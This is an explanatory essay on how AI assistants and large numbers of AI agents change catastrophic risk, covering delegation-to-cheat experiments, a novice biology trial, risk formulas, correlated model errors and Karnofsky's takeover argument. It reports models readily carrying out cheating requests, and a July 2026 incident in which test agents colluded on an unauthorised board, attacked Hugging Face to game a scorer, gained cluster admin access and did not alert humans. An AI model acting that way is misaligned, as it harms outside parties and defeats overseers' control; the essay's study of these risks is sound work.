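Psychologists have compared human and machine helpers by asking both to cheat for small sums. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test in which participants see a die roll and earn one cent for each point they report. Someone who reports a six on all ten rolls earns 60 cents.

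In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who delegated gave their instructions in one of three ways. Some wrote an exact rule for each roll, some chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, and some set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results of the two were nearly the same:

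| Who or what reported the rolls | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following an exact rule | about 75% |
| A machine trained on chosen examples | about 50% |
| A machine with a profit dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had expected the dial and the examples to encourage cheating, because both let people get the money without telling the machine to lie, but they had not expected honesty to drop among people who wrote exact rules. The participants who reported their own rolls did the same task without an assistant, so they are the right baseline for a new user. Compared with them, people who used a machine were 5 to 17 times as likely to cheat.

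In another experiment, 390 people each wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. Another 975 people played the human agents and were offered a bonus for following the instructions. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that GPT-4 carried out 93% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, while the humans carried out 42%.

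The pattern was the same in a tax game, in which participants declared their earnings and 35% of the declared sum went to the Red Cross. GPT-4 obeyed 61% of the requests for full cheating, and human agents obeyed 26%. People also asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from humans this time, telling machines to declare 83% of the income on average and humans 85%.

In the die-roll experiment, 55 of the 390 instructions to machines (14%) were to cheat fully. By a rough calculation, about 13% of people would get fully dishonest reports from a helper that complied as often as the machine did, and about 6% from one that complied as often as humans did. In the earlier experiments, about 5% of people who reported their own rolls cheated at all. The samples differ, so small gaps mean little. But in this task, a human helper with a conscience left cheating at roughly the same level as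 when people acted alone, while the machine more than doubled it.

Warnings helped, but not reliably. Without any, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the full-cheating requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Köbis and colleagues tried three messages, ranging from a general reminder about fairness to a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, and put each in either the system's standing instructions or the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly refused after any of them. The other three models still complied in most cases unless the flat ban came at the end of the request. Köbis told Scientific American that writing such a ban for every possible misuse isn't practical. Agne Kajackaite, a behavioural economist who wasn't involved, told the magazine that the research was "well executed" and had high statistical power.

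Köbis and colleagues also argue that total dishonesty would rise even if people never asked a machine for anything worse than they would ask of a human, because people would delegate much more often. But they also note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, and that 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

We can't apply these percentages to catastrophes. The participants could gain only a few cents, and someone planning mass murder has presumably overcome more than discomfort about lying. Developers also train models to refuse requests about weapons much more firmly than requests about dice, and all four models are now old. But the experiments do show that a human helper's reluctance prevents some harm, and that an AI assistant lacks that reluctance unless someone builds it in.

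### Acting at a distance

People can also behave worse through an assistant because they feel less responsible. Gratch and Fast (2022), in *The power to harm*, review research on people who act through others. Such people tend to believe they are behaving ethically, yet they show less kindness to those affected. They also receive less blame for lapses and expect less retaliation. The paper also reviews studies in which people were less ethical and more willing to deceive when they acted through AI agents.

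*The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) reports one set of those experiments. The researchers asked participants which negotiating tactics they approved of, including lying, withholding information and manipulating the other side's emotions. They told some participants that their answers described their own preferences, and others that their answers would program an agent to negotiate for them. People with little negotiating experience accepted more deception when an agent would do the deceiving. Experienced negotiators were comfortable with questionable tactics either way.

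In another experiment, participants programmed an agent to bargain with a person for real money. Before sending it out, they negotiated once against somebody else's agent, whose behaviour the researchers controlled. They could then change their own agent's settings. Those who had faced a tough negotiator became much more willing to let their agent lie and manipulate. If this holds outside the laboratory, the effect could reinforce itself, since each person who sends out a ruthless agent gives others a reason to do the same. Gratch (2023), in *How AI Will Change the Workplace*, attributes part of the change to missing social checks. Face to face, people feel guilty about exploiting a partner, and colleagues object when someone behaves unethically.

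The evidence on this is divided. De Melo and colleagues (2018) found, in a result Mell and colleagues later set out to test, that people who programmed an agent treated others more fairly than people who acted for themselves, perhaps because planning ahead makes them think about fairness in general. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* also reports a good effect, in a game where a group loses out unless its members together contribute enough. But it cites a study by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. Whether an assistant makes its user more or less honest therefore seems to depend on the task, how the user gives instructions and who or what the user is dealing with.

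### A laboratory trial with novices

Causing a catastrophe usually takes skill as well as bad intentions. The best test of how much an assistant adds to a beginner's skill compared people who had AI and the internet with similar people who had only the internet, which is the right baseline. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other 76.

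Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model how a biologist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Nobody gave the participants a method, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

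The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%).

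Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish, overestimating both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them.

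Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. Their best estimate was that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same people made the same number of attempts and nothing else changed, the risk from these new users would rise by about 42%, with a range from a 26% fall to a 162% rise.

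The results for partial progress were clearer. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. People with AI also began more of the tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, but the trial was too short to test this.

Several things limited what the assistants could do. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice has trouble recognising such errors. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. (Watching someone do a procedure may teach more than reading about it.)

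The internet group's result shows that the baseline isn't zero. About one novice in 15 completed the core tasks with a search engine and no teacher. But they worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks as separate exercises, some of them simplified. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so they warn against concluding that any participant could have carried out the whole process independently.

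They also warn against treating the trial as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and newer systems, especially those specialised in biology, make fewer of the mistakes that held the participants back. The trial also tested the models' advice more than their ability to act, since the participants still did every experiment by hand.

### How many more people would try

The trial paid all 153 participants to try, so it can't show whether an assistant leads more people to attempt something dangerous. This could be the largest effect on new users, because someone who would never have begun a four-year project may begin it if an assistant shortens it to 20 weeks.

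In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 a package. The company judged that this person could not have built the essential parts without Claude. Another criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, which would normally have taken a team. More reassuringly, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that most of the attackers it had caught were using AI to speed up methods they already knew.

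These cases show that new attackers exist, but a company can only describe the ones it catches, and nobody knows how many others there are. Criminals were also selling ransomware to unskilled buyers long before Claude existed, so some of this seller's customers might otherwise have bought it from someone else.

Risk models have to make some assumption about the number of attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models the danger that an AI assistant helps novices make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. In simplified form, the expected harm that the assistant adds each year is

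aD(p₁ − p₀),

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of success with the assistant and with no AI at all, averaged over the time that people put in. This uses the right baseline for each attempt. But it assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, so it leaves out anyone who tries only because the assistant exists.

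The formula leaves out any rise in the number of attempts, which can matter more than everything it includes. Suppose there are ten attempts a year and the assistant raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%. Expected successes rise from 0.1 to 0.2 a year. If the number of attempts also rises to 50, expected successes rise to 1 a year, an increase nine times as large as the formula gives.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the number of attackers separately in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the risk-management organisation SaferAI. Their nine models cover cyberattacks from amateur phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to espionage by governments. In each model, the expected yearly loss is the number of attackers multiplied by how often each tries, the probability that an attempt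 succeeds, and the damage a success does.

For example, suppose AI raises the number of attackers by 50%, the attempts per attacker by 20% and the chance of success by 50%, and leaves the damage unchanged. The risk rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 2.7. A laboratory test of success rates would detect only the higher success rate, a factor of 1.5. Murray and colleagues split such an increase among its causes by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here, the new attackers account for 41% of the increase, the extra attempts for 18% and the higher success rate for 41%.

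Estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine models, and the risk from amateur phishing rose the most. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change, partly because frequent attacks make the attacker easier for police to find. The other three quantities each mattered a lot in some models and little in others. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Risk fell in the models of government espionage and ransomware against large companies, and the explanation given was that current AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers.

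These figures come more from judgement than from measurement. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the values in one of the risk models, and language models simulating experts estimated the rest. Where Murray and colleagues could compare the two sets of estimates, they were close on chances of success, but the language models' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed widely among themselves. The number of additional attackers, which is essential to the sum for new users, is therefore one of the numbers that experts know least about. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The risk models also measure money lost, not lives, and don't include improvements that defenders might make in response.

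### Bostrom's argument about the few

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a few extra attackers would be enough to cause a disaster if the technology were sufficiently destructive. People's motives vary so widely that any large population includes a few who would choose mass destruction, even if it killed them too. They can't achieve it at present, but if some invention made it cheap and easy, and the police couldn't stop them beforehand, civilisation would almost certainly suffer a disaster.

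Bostrom's main illustration is nuclear weapons. They require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to make that only states have managed it. Physicists in the 1930s couldn't have known this. Bostrom asks how cities would have survived if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with household materials. Most people would never have used such a weapon, but very few people would have been needed to destroy cities.

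The argument depends on how many people have the means to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one person in ten million would do so if able to. There is about a 10% chance that a group of a million people includes at least one such person. A group of a hundred million would include ten on average, and the chance that it includes none is about 1 in 22,000. Even if only one person in a billion would do so, the larger group would have about a 10% chance of including one. So a product that is safe in a pilot with a million users could be disastrous with a hundred million, even if the product and the kind of people who use it stay the same.

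Bostrom claims only that some future technology might be such an invention, not that AI assistants are. An assistant would qualify if it gave an ordinary person who wanted to cause a catastrophe all the help they needed to do so. The novice trial suggests that 2025 models were far from doing this in biology.

### What holds the number down

Most new users are harmless, and an assistant doesn't change that. The sum already allows for it, because someone with no wish to cause harm and no access to anything dangerous contributes practically nothing to u₁ or u₀. But their harmlessness can't cancel out the danger from the few, since a hundred million people who cause no catastrophes still leave the ones that somebody else causes. (They can lower the total if they use their assistants for defence.)

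How much an assistant helps the few who want mass destruction depends on what has been stopping them. It makes little difference if they already spend years acquiring the necessary skill, but it could make a great deal of difference if lack of skill is what stopped them, as the Effective Altruism Forum post on bioterrorism argues. There are so few past cases that either could be true.

Refusals stop some people, but how many depends on whether the same person can keep asking. Suppose an AI model refuses 90% of dangerous requests. If the refusals are random, someone who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting an answer at least once. If the model always refuses the same requests, asking again doesn't help, but rewording might. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* treats safeguards mainly as a way to make misuse take more effort. Testers measure how long it takes to get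 past the safeguards, and a mathematical model then estimates how many people would run out of time.

Even if the assistant refuses every harmful request, a new user can still do whatever they could have done alone, so u₁ equals u₀. A human helper who refuses can also warn the police. A developer could come closer to this by limiting who gets the full capabilities, or by monitoring conversations and reporting the most serious ones, which would somewhat reduce everyone's privacy.

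Physical obstacles may be the strongest protection in biology and chemistry. The participants in the novice trial had a working laboratory, which a person at home doesn't have. Suppliers of dangerous materials can check who is buying, and a procedure that requires manual skill is still difficult after someone has explained it well. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, trained scientists and its own production plant, fell far short of the mass deaths it wanted.

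This protection is weaker when every step happens on a computer. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took over AISI's simulated company network at a median cost of $168. An unskilled person with unrestricted access to such an agent would no longer need a team, years of training or much money to break into a network. They would still need a target whose failure could kill large numbers of people, and a way to keep it from being repaired in time.

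## Copies that fail together or work together

Adding up the agents' rates gives a good estimate of total risk only if the agents fail independently. AI agents often don't, because many of them are copies of the same few models and copies can share a fault.

Suppose 1,000 AI agents each have a 0.1% chance of failing this year (the numbers are invented). If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If they all share a fault that has a 0.1% chance of appearing, the chance of any failure is 0.1%, but if the fault appears, all 1,000 fail at once. The expected number of failures is 1 in both cases.

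Which case is worse depends on how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe. If one is enough, for example because each agent runs a laboratory that stores a deadly pathogen, the independent agents are about 630 times as dangerous. Now suppose that the agents run substations and a national power grid collapses only if 100 of them fail together. The chance that 100 independent agents fail in the same year is below 1 in 10^150, while the shared fault still has a 0.1% chance of stopping them all. The shared fault becomes the worse of the two once a catastrophe takes six or more failures. (The chance of at least five independent failures is about 0.4%, and of at least six about 0.06%.)

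Real copies are somewhere in between. If a tenth of each agent's 0.1% chance of failure comes from a shared fault and the rest from its own mistakes, the chance of at least one failure only falls from 63% to 59%. But the shared fault raises the chance that all 1,000 fail together from practically zero to 1 in 10,000.

Shared faults also change how much risk an extra copy adds. In the earlier worked example, 10,000 agents joined 1,000 humans who all stayed, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. If all of the agents' danger came from one shared fault, the chance would rise only to 0.10001%, because all 10,000 would fail together or not at all. But any catastrophe they caused would involve all 10,000 agents and would probably be much larger.

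### Known differences and shared uncertainty

An average failure rate of 0.1% can mean that some agents are more dangerous than others, or that all of them run on the same model and nobody knows how dangerous it is. These two cases have opposite effects on the chance that at least one agent fails.

Known differences in the agents' failure rates raise the chance of at least one failure. Suppose ten of the 1,000 agents have a 10% chance of failing and the other 990 can't fail. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If one agent were certain to fail and the other 999 couldn't, that chance would be 100%. This happens because the chance that no agent fails is the product of the agents' separate chances of not failing, and for a given average rate that product is largest when all the rates are equal.

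When all the agents share a failure rate, uncertainty about that rate lowers the chance of at least one failure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is flawed and every agent has a 1% failure rate, and a 90% chance that no agent can fail. The average rate is 0.1%. If the model is flawed, 1,000 agents will almost certainly produce at least one failure, and about ten on average. Otherwise there are none. The overall chance of at least one failure is therefore about 10%, compared with 63% if the rate were known to be 0.1%.

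| 1,000 agents with an average rate of 0.1% | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of at least 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, all with the same known rate | 63% | practically zero |
| Ten agents at 10%, the rest at zero | 65% | zero |
| 10% chance that all have a 1% rate, otherwise zero | 10% | practically zero |
| One fault that stops all of them together | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With ten agents, the uncertain model and the known rate both give about a 1% chance of failure, so a developer needs only the average rate. With 1,000 agents, using the average rate alone makes the estimated chance six times too high. Adding still more agents would leave the chance at 10%, but would cause more failures if the model turned out to be flawed.

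Developers can also learn about a shared rate from experience. If 100 agents run for a year without failing, the probability that the model is flawed falls from 10% to about 4%, and with 1,000 agents it falls to about 1 in 200,000. If every agent were known to have a 0.1% rate, a clean year would only be good luck and wouldn't change the estimate. A small first release is therefore worth more when the main doubt is whether the model itself is flawed, though it can't rule out a fault that appears only under conditions that haven't happened yet.

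### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using models from several companies protects against shared failures less than the number of companies suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

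Better models may therefore fail less often but be more likely to fail together when they do. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reached this conclusion using simulated financial markets, where the failures of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weak models from the same company. Its theory predicts that the risk from such correlation persists as the number of agents grows, but the experiments did not test this.

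When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

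Comparing models in pairs can also underestimate how often all of them fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and every model got the same 17 problems wrong. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about seven such problems. The excess appeared again in other open-ended maths problems but not in other subjects.

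For forecasts, one can convert a correlation into a number of independent opinions. If N agents make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 forecasters. Between different models it was 0.40, and ten agents were worth 2.2. The formula can't exceed 1/ρ, so at these correlations even a million copies of one model would be worth less than 1.5 independent forecasters.

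Some of this agreement has causes other than flaws in the models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong, in some cases because the test was flawed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events, but any sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something surprising happens.

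People share mistakes too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers or teams separately write the same program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, which also had substantial failures in common. AI and people probably differ in degree. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did.

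These measurements all cover ordinary mistakes. Two models that misread the same law might respond differently to a request to attack a power grid. But there is some evidence that models share weaknesses under attack. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also describes research in which inputs designed to fool one model fooled others with a similar structure.

### When copies fail at the same moment

Copies with the same fault fail together only if something triggers it in all of them at the same time, such as a bad update or a message that an attacker sends to every copy. If a model goes wrong only on one rare kind of request, and its copies receive that request on different days, their failures are spread out and the calculation that assumes independent failures is roughly right.

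Agents can also trigger one another. Chan and colleagues give the example of the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading programs reacted to each other's sales and helped drive American share prices down within minutes. Each program could have passed a test in which it ran alone.

Copies are less alike when they have different instructions and tools. In the forecasting experiment, some agents were told to bet against the truth, and their errors had a correlation of −0.33 with those of honest agents. A developer could therefore reduce some shared failures by varying the copies' instructions and tools, though this won't remove a fault that appears under every set of instructions.

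Shared faults are especially harmful when one AI checks another. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in 1% of its tasks, and a reviewing agent that fails independently misses 1% of those errors. One task in 10,000 then contains an undetected error. If whatever causes the error also prevents the reviewer from seeing it, the rate rises to one in 100. Kim and colleagues found a milder form of this when they used models to grade other models. The graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves.

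*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures in groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they have compatible goals but get in each other's way, conflict when their goals clash, and collude when they cooperate though people don't want them to. Colluding agents' failures are linked because the agents are helping each other, whether or not they share a fault.

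### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest case of collusion so far took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards and launched tens of thousands of agents, giving each one a piece of software to break into. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

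The outside organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July, five days after an agent set it up.

Many of the agents had the same trigger, a task they couldn't solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. Most of the activity came from a single internal research model, so the agents were largely copies with the same habits facing the same kind of obstacle.

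The agents mainly wanted a passing score. They had already worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The researchers used an AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help other agents. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

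OpenAI also describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often planned to deceive the scorer but rarely seemed to have the goal of deceiving humans.

Whether an agent joined depended heavily on what the others were doing. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose to more than 90%. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that hesitated because nobody had authorised the attack, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead. A few agents refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did, some because they saw no way to.

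A test of one agent at a time would have missed this, because the agent would have had no one to join. But the 90% isn't a general rate of misbehaviour, because the agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and many were there because they were already looking for a way to cheat. The missing safeguards mattered too. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. It also says that the monitoring system it was running by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, although by then it had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

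The outside investigation was limited because OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators also had so much material that they relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", for much of the analysis. The damage was far from catastrophic. Still, hundreds of agents took part in a serious attack that no human had ordered.

### Conspiracies without recruiting

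A conspiracy of 700 people would be hard to organise in a few days and harder to keep secret. If each member had a 1% chance of telling the authorities, independently of the rest, the chance that nobody told would be 0.99^700, or about 1 in 1,100. The Gunpowder Plot of 1605 had only about 13 main conspirators, and it failed after an anonymous letter warned a member of the House of Lords to stay away from Parliament.

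Copies of one model may not have this problem. Suppose they share the same disposition, with a 1% chance that every copy would report a plot and a 99% chance that none would. Each copy is as likely to report as each human in the example, but the plot now has a 99% chance of staying secret. As with the power grid, a conspiracy leads to catastrophe only if many agents fail together, so similarity between the agents makes catastrophe more likely.

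The July agents also needed little persuading to cooperate. Nobody paid or threatened them, and many shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing. Wijk and colleagues noticed no attempts to free-ride on the others' work, which is a constant problem in human groups. But the agents sometimes duplicated or obstructed each other's work, and one complained on the board that others had ignored its requests to pause.

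Human conspirators aren't independent of each other either. They recruit friends and people who share their beliefs, and armies and intelligence services can keep thousands of people quiet with oaths, pay and punishment. But a human organisation takes years to build this kind of loyalty, while a developer can immediately get a thousand more agents with the same dispositions by starting another thousand copies.

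If developers trained each copy to have even a 1% chance of reporting a plot, and the copies decided independently, at least one copy in a group of 700 would almost certainly report it. The copies would also need a way to report it, which some of the July agents thought they lacked. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

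### The argument from the number of copies

In 2022, before today's agents existed, Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Much of the earlier discussion had concerned a single superintelligence that could outthink humanity.

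Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, and his estimate of the number of copies relies on this difference. He assumed that the first human-level AI would appear around 2036, after a training run of about 10^30 calculations, and that each copy would then need about 10^14 calculations per second. The computers used for training could therefore supply 10^16 seconds of running time, enough to run about 320 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

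Other assumptions give very different numbers. *How large of an army could you make*, a forum post on using such copies for safety research, assumed that each would need a thousand times as much computing power. It estimated that by 2050 a developer could run about a million copies, each at 100 times human speed, though this could be off by a factor of roughly 1,000 in either direction.

Karnofsky asked what would happen if AI systems coordinated to overthrow humanity, and left why they would do so for later posts. He argued that rival companies' AIs wouldn't keep each other in check if they were willing to side with each other against people. He also expected a large population of AIs to find a way to avoid being switched off, for example by getting human allies to rent servers for them.

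A common objection is that adding copies of an agent gets more work done but doesn't add ability. OpenAI didn't create GPT-4 by running many copies of GPT-3, and a thousand mediocre chess players who vote on each move won't beat a grandmaster. Some work also can't be divided among copies. *How large of an army could you make* gives the example of a mathematics olympiad problem, which a billion people couldn't solve in one second but one person with a billion seconds, or about 31 years, probably could.

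The strength of this objection depends on whether the agents can recognise a right answer. If they can't, they have to vote or average, and copies that make the same mistakes add almost nothing, as in the forecasting experiment. But a group that can recognise a right answer needs only one agent to find it. The 15 models tested on Colombian law scored 84.3% by voting, and would have scored 98.4% if they could have checked their answers. Hacking usually works this way, because an agent can tell whether it has broken in, and once one agent finds a way, all the others can use it.

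The July incident is evidence against the strongest version of the objection. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. For example, when an agent ended its own run to see how the scorer reacted, only the agents still running could use the result. But the group never fooled the scorer, which was its main aim, during the period studied, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction.

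The number of agents has also grown faster than Karnofsky assumed. Li and Bye project tens to hundreds of millions of top-model agents by the end of 2027, a range that includes his figure of 320 million, about nine years earlier than he assumed. But he assumed copies that could do anything a remote worker can do, and in Epoch AI's tests of November 2026 no model met the standard for an employee.

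Cooperation needed less explanation than he had assumed, since the July agents began working together even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. But they were trying to get a better test score, and all of them ran on OpenAI's models, so the incident is weak evidence about whether rival companies' AIs would side with each other.

The evidence is mixed on whether people could simply switch the agents off. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time, and the attack soon died down. The investigators don't know why the agents stopped, but it wasn't because OpenAI had noticed the attack, since its monitoring only raised the alarm a week later, on 19 July. That same day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

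## When added agents also defend

An agent that can break into Hugging Face could also tell the company how to fix the vulnerability it used. Adding up the rates at which agents cause catastrophes leaves out this benefit. If the added agents prevent more catastrophes than they cause, total risk falls even when they coexist with the existing agents instead of replacing them.

To include defence, suppose the added agents stop a fraction f of all the catastrophes that humans and AI agents would otherwise cause. With H humans and A agents, the sum of the rates becomes

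(1 − f)(Hh + Arh).

This is lower than the original Hh if

f > x/(1 + x), where x = Ar/H.

Here x is the agents' combined danger divided by the humans'. In the earlier worked example, 10,000 agents that were each ten times safer than a human joined 1,000 humans. That makes x equal to 1, so the agents would have to stop more than half of all catastrophes. With 100,000 agents, x would be 10, and they would have to stop more than 91%. (Defence that takes away the means to cause a catastrophe lowers Sotos's E and counts towards f too.)

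Using a single f assumes that the agents are as good at stopping one another as at stopping people, which may be false if they are copies with the same blind spots. Some of the added agents will also work for attackers, so f could fall as more are added.

### More agents on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put in more effort. They model conflict using a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any level of effort on each side. Earlier researchers often defined the balance as if only the ratio of attack to defence spending mattered, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, it needs $6 million to overcome $2 million.

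The scale of attack and defense can matter as well. A country that can afford to fortify only half its border leaves the other half open to invasion. If the country and its enemy both double their spending, it can fortify the whole border. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany invaded through Belgium.

Their model of software works in a similar way. A program has N undiscovered flaws, and both sides search for them independently. A flaw is useful to attackers only if defenders haven't found it too. If attackers find a of the flaws and defenders find b, the attackers end up with an average of

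a(1 − b/N)

usable flaws. Suppose the program has ten. If each side finds one, the attackers have 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, they have 2.5, a quarter of the total. If each finds nine, they are back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, they have none. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

In this model, twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until none are left. In a variant with diminishing returns, each side finds any given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−s), where s is its search effort, for example the number of agents multiplied by the time they spend. The share of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss is then

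(1 − e^(−s))e^(−s).

The attackers' share is about 9% at s = 0.1, peaks at 25% at s = 0.69 and falls to about 5% at s = 3. The same increase in the number of agents can therefore raise or lower it. If both sides get ten times as many agents, the share rises from 9% to 23% when s starts at 0.1, but falls from 19% to 5% when s starts at 0.3.

Even a small share of usable flaws can be too much if attackers need only one. In a system with 1,000 flaws, they would still have about 47 usable ones at s = 3. The chance that they have at least one falls below 5% only when s reaches about 10.

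The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. But Demirer and colleagues found that developers write far more code with AI tools. Some of that code will contain flaws. If the system grew from 1,000 flaws to 10,000 while s rose from 0.69 to 3, the attackers' share would fall from 25% to 5%, but the number of flaws they could use would nearly double, from 250 to 473. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools would decisively favour defence only if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

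Similarity between AI models could help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than human experts do, which leaves attackers with fewer flaws that defenders have missed. There are already signs of this overlap. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained in May 2026 that the kernel's security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

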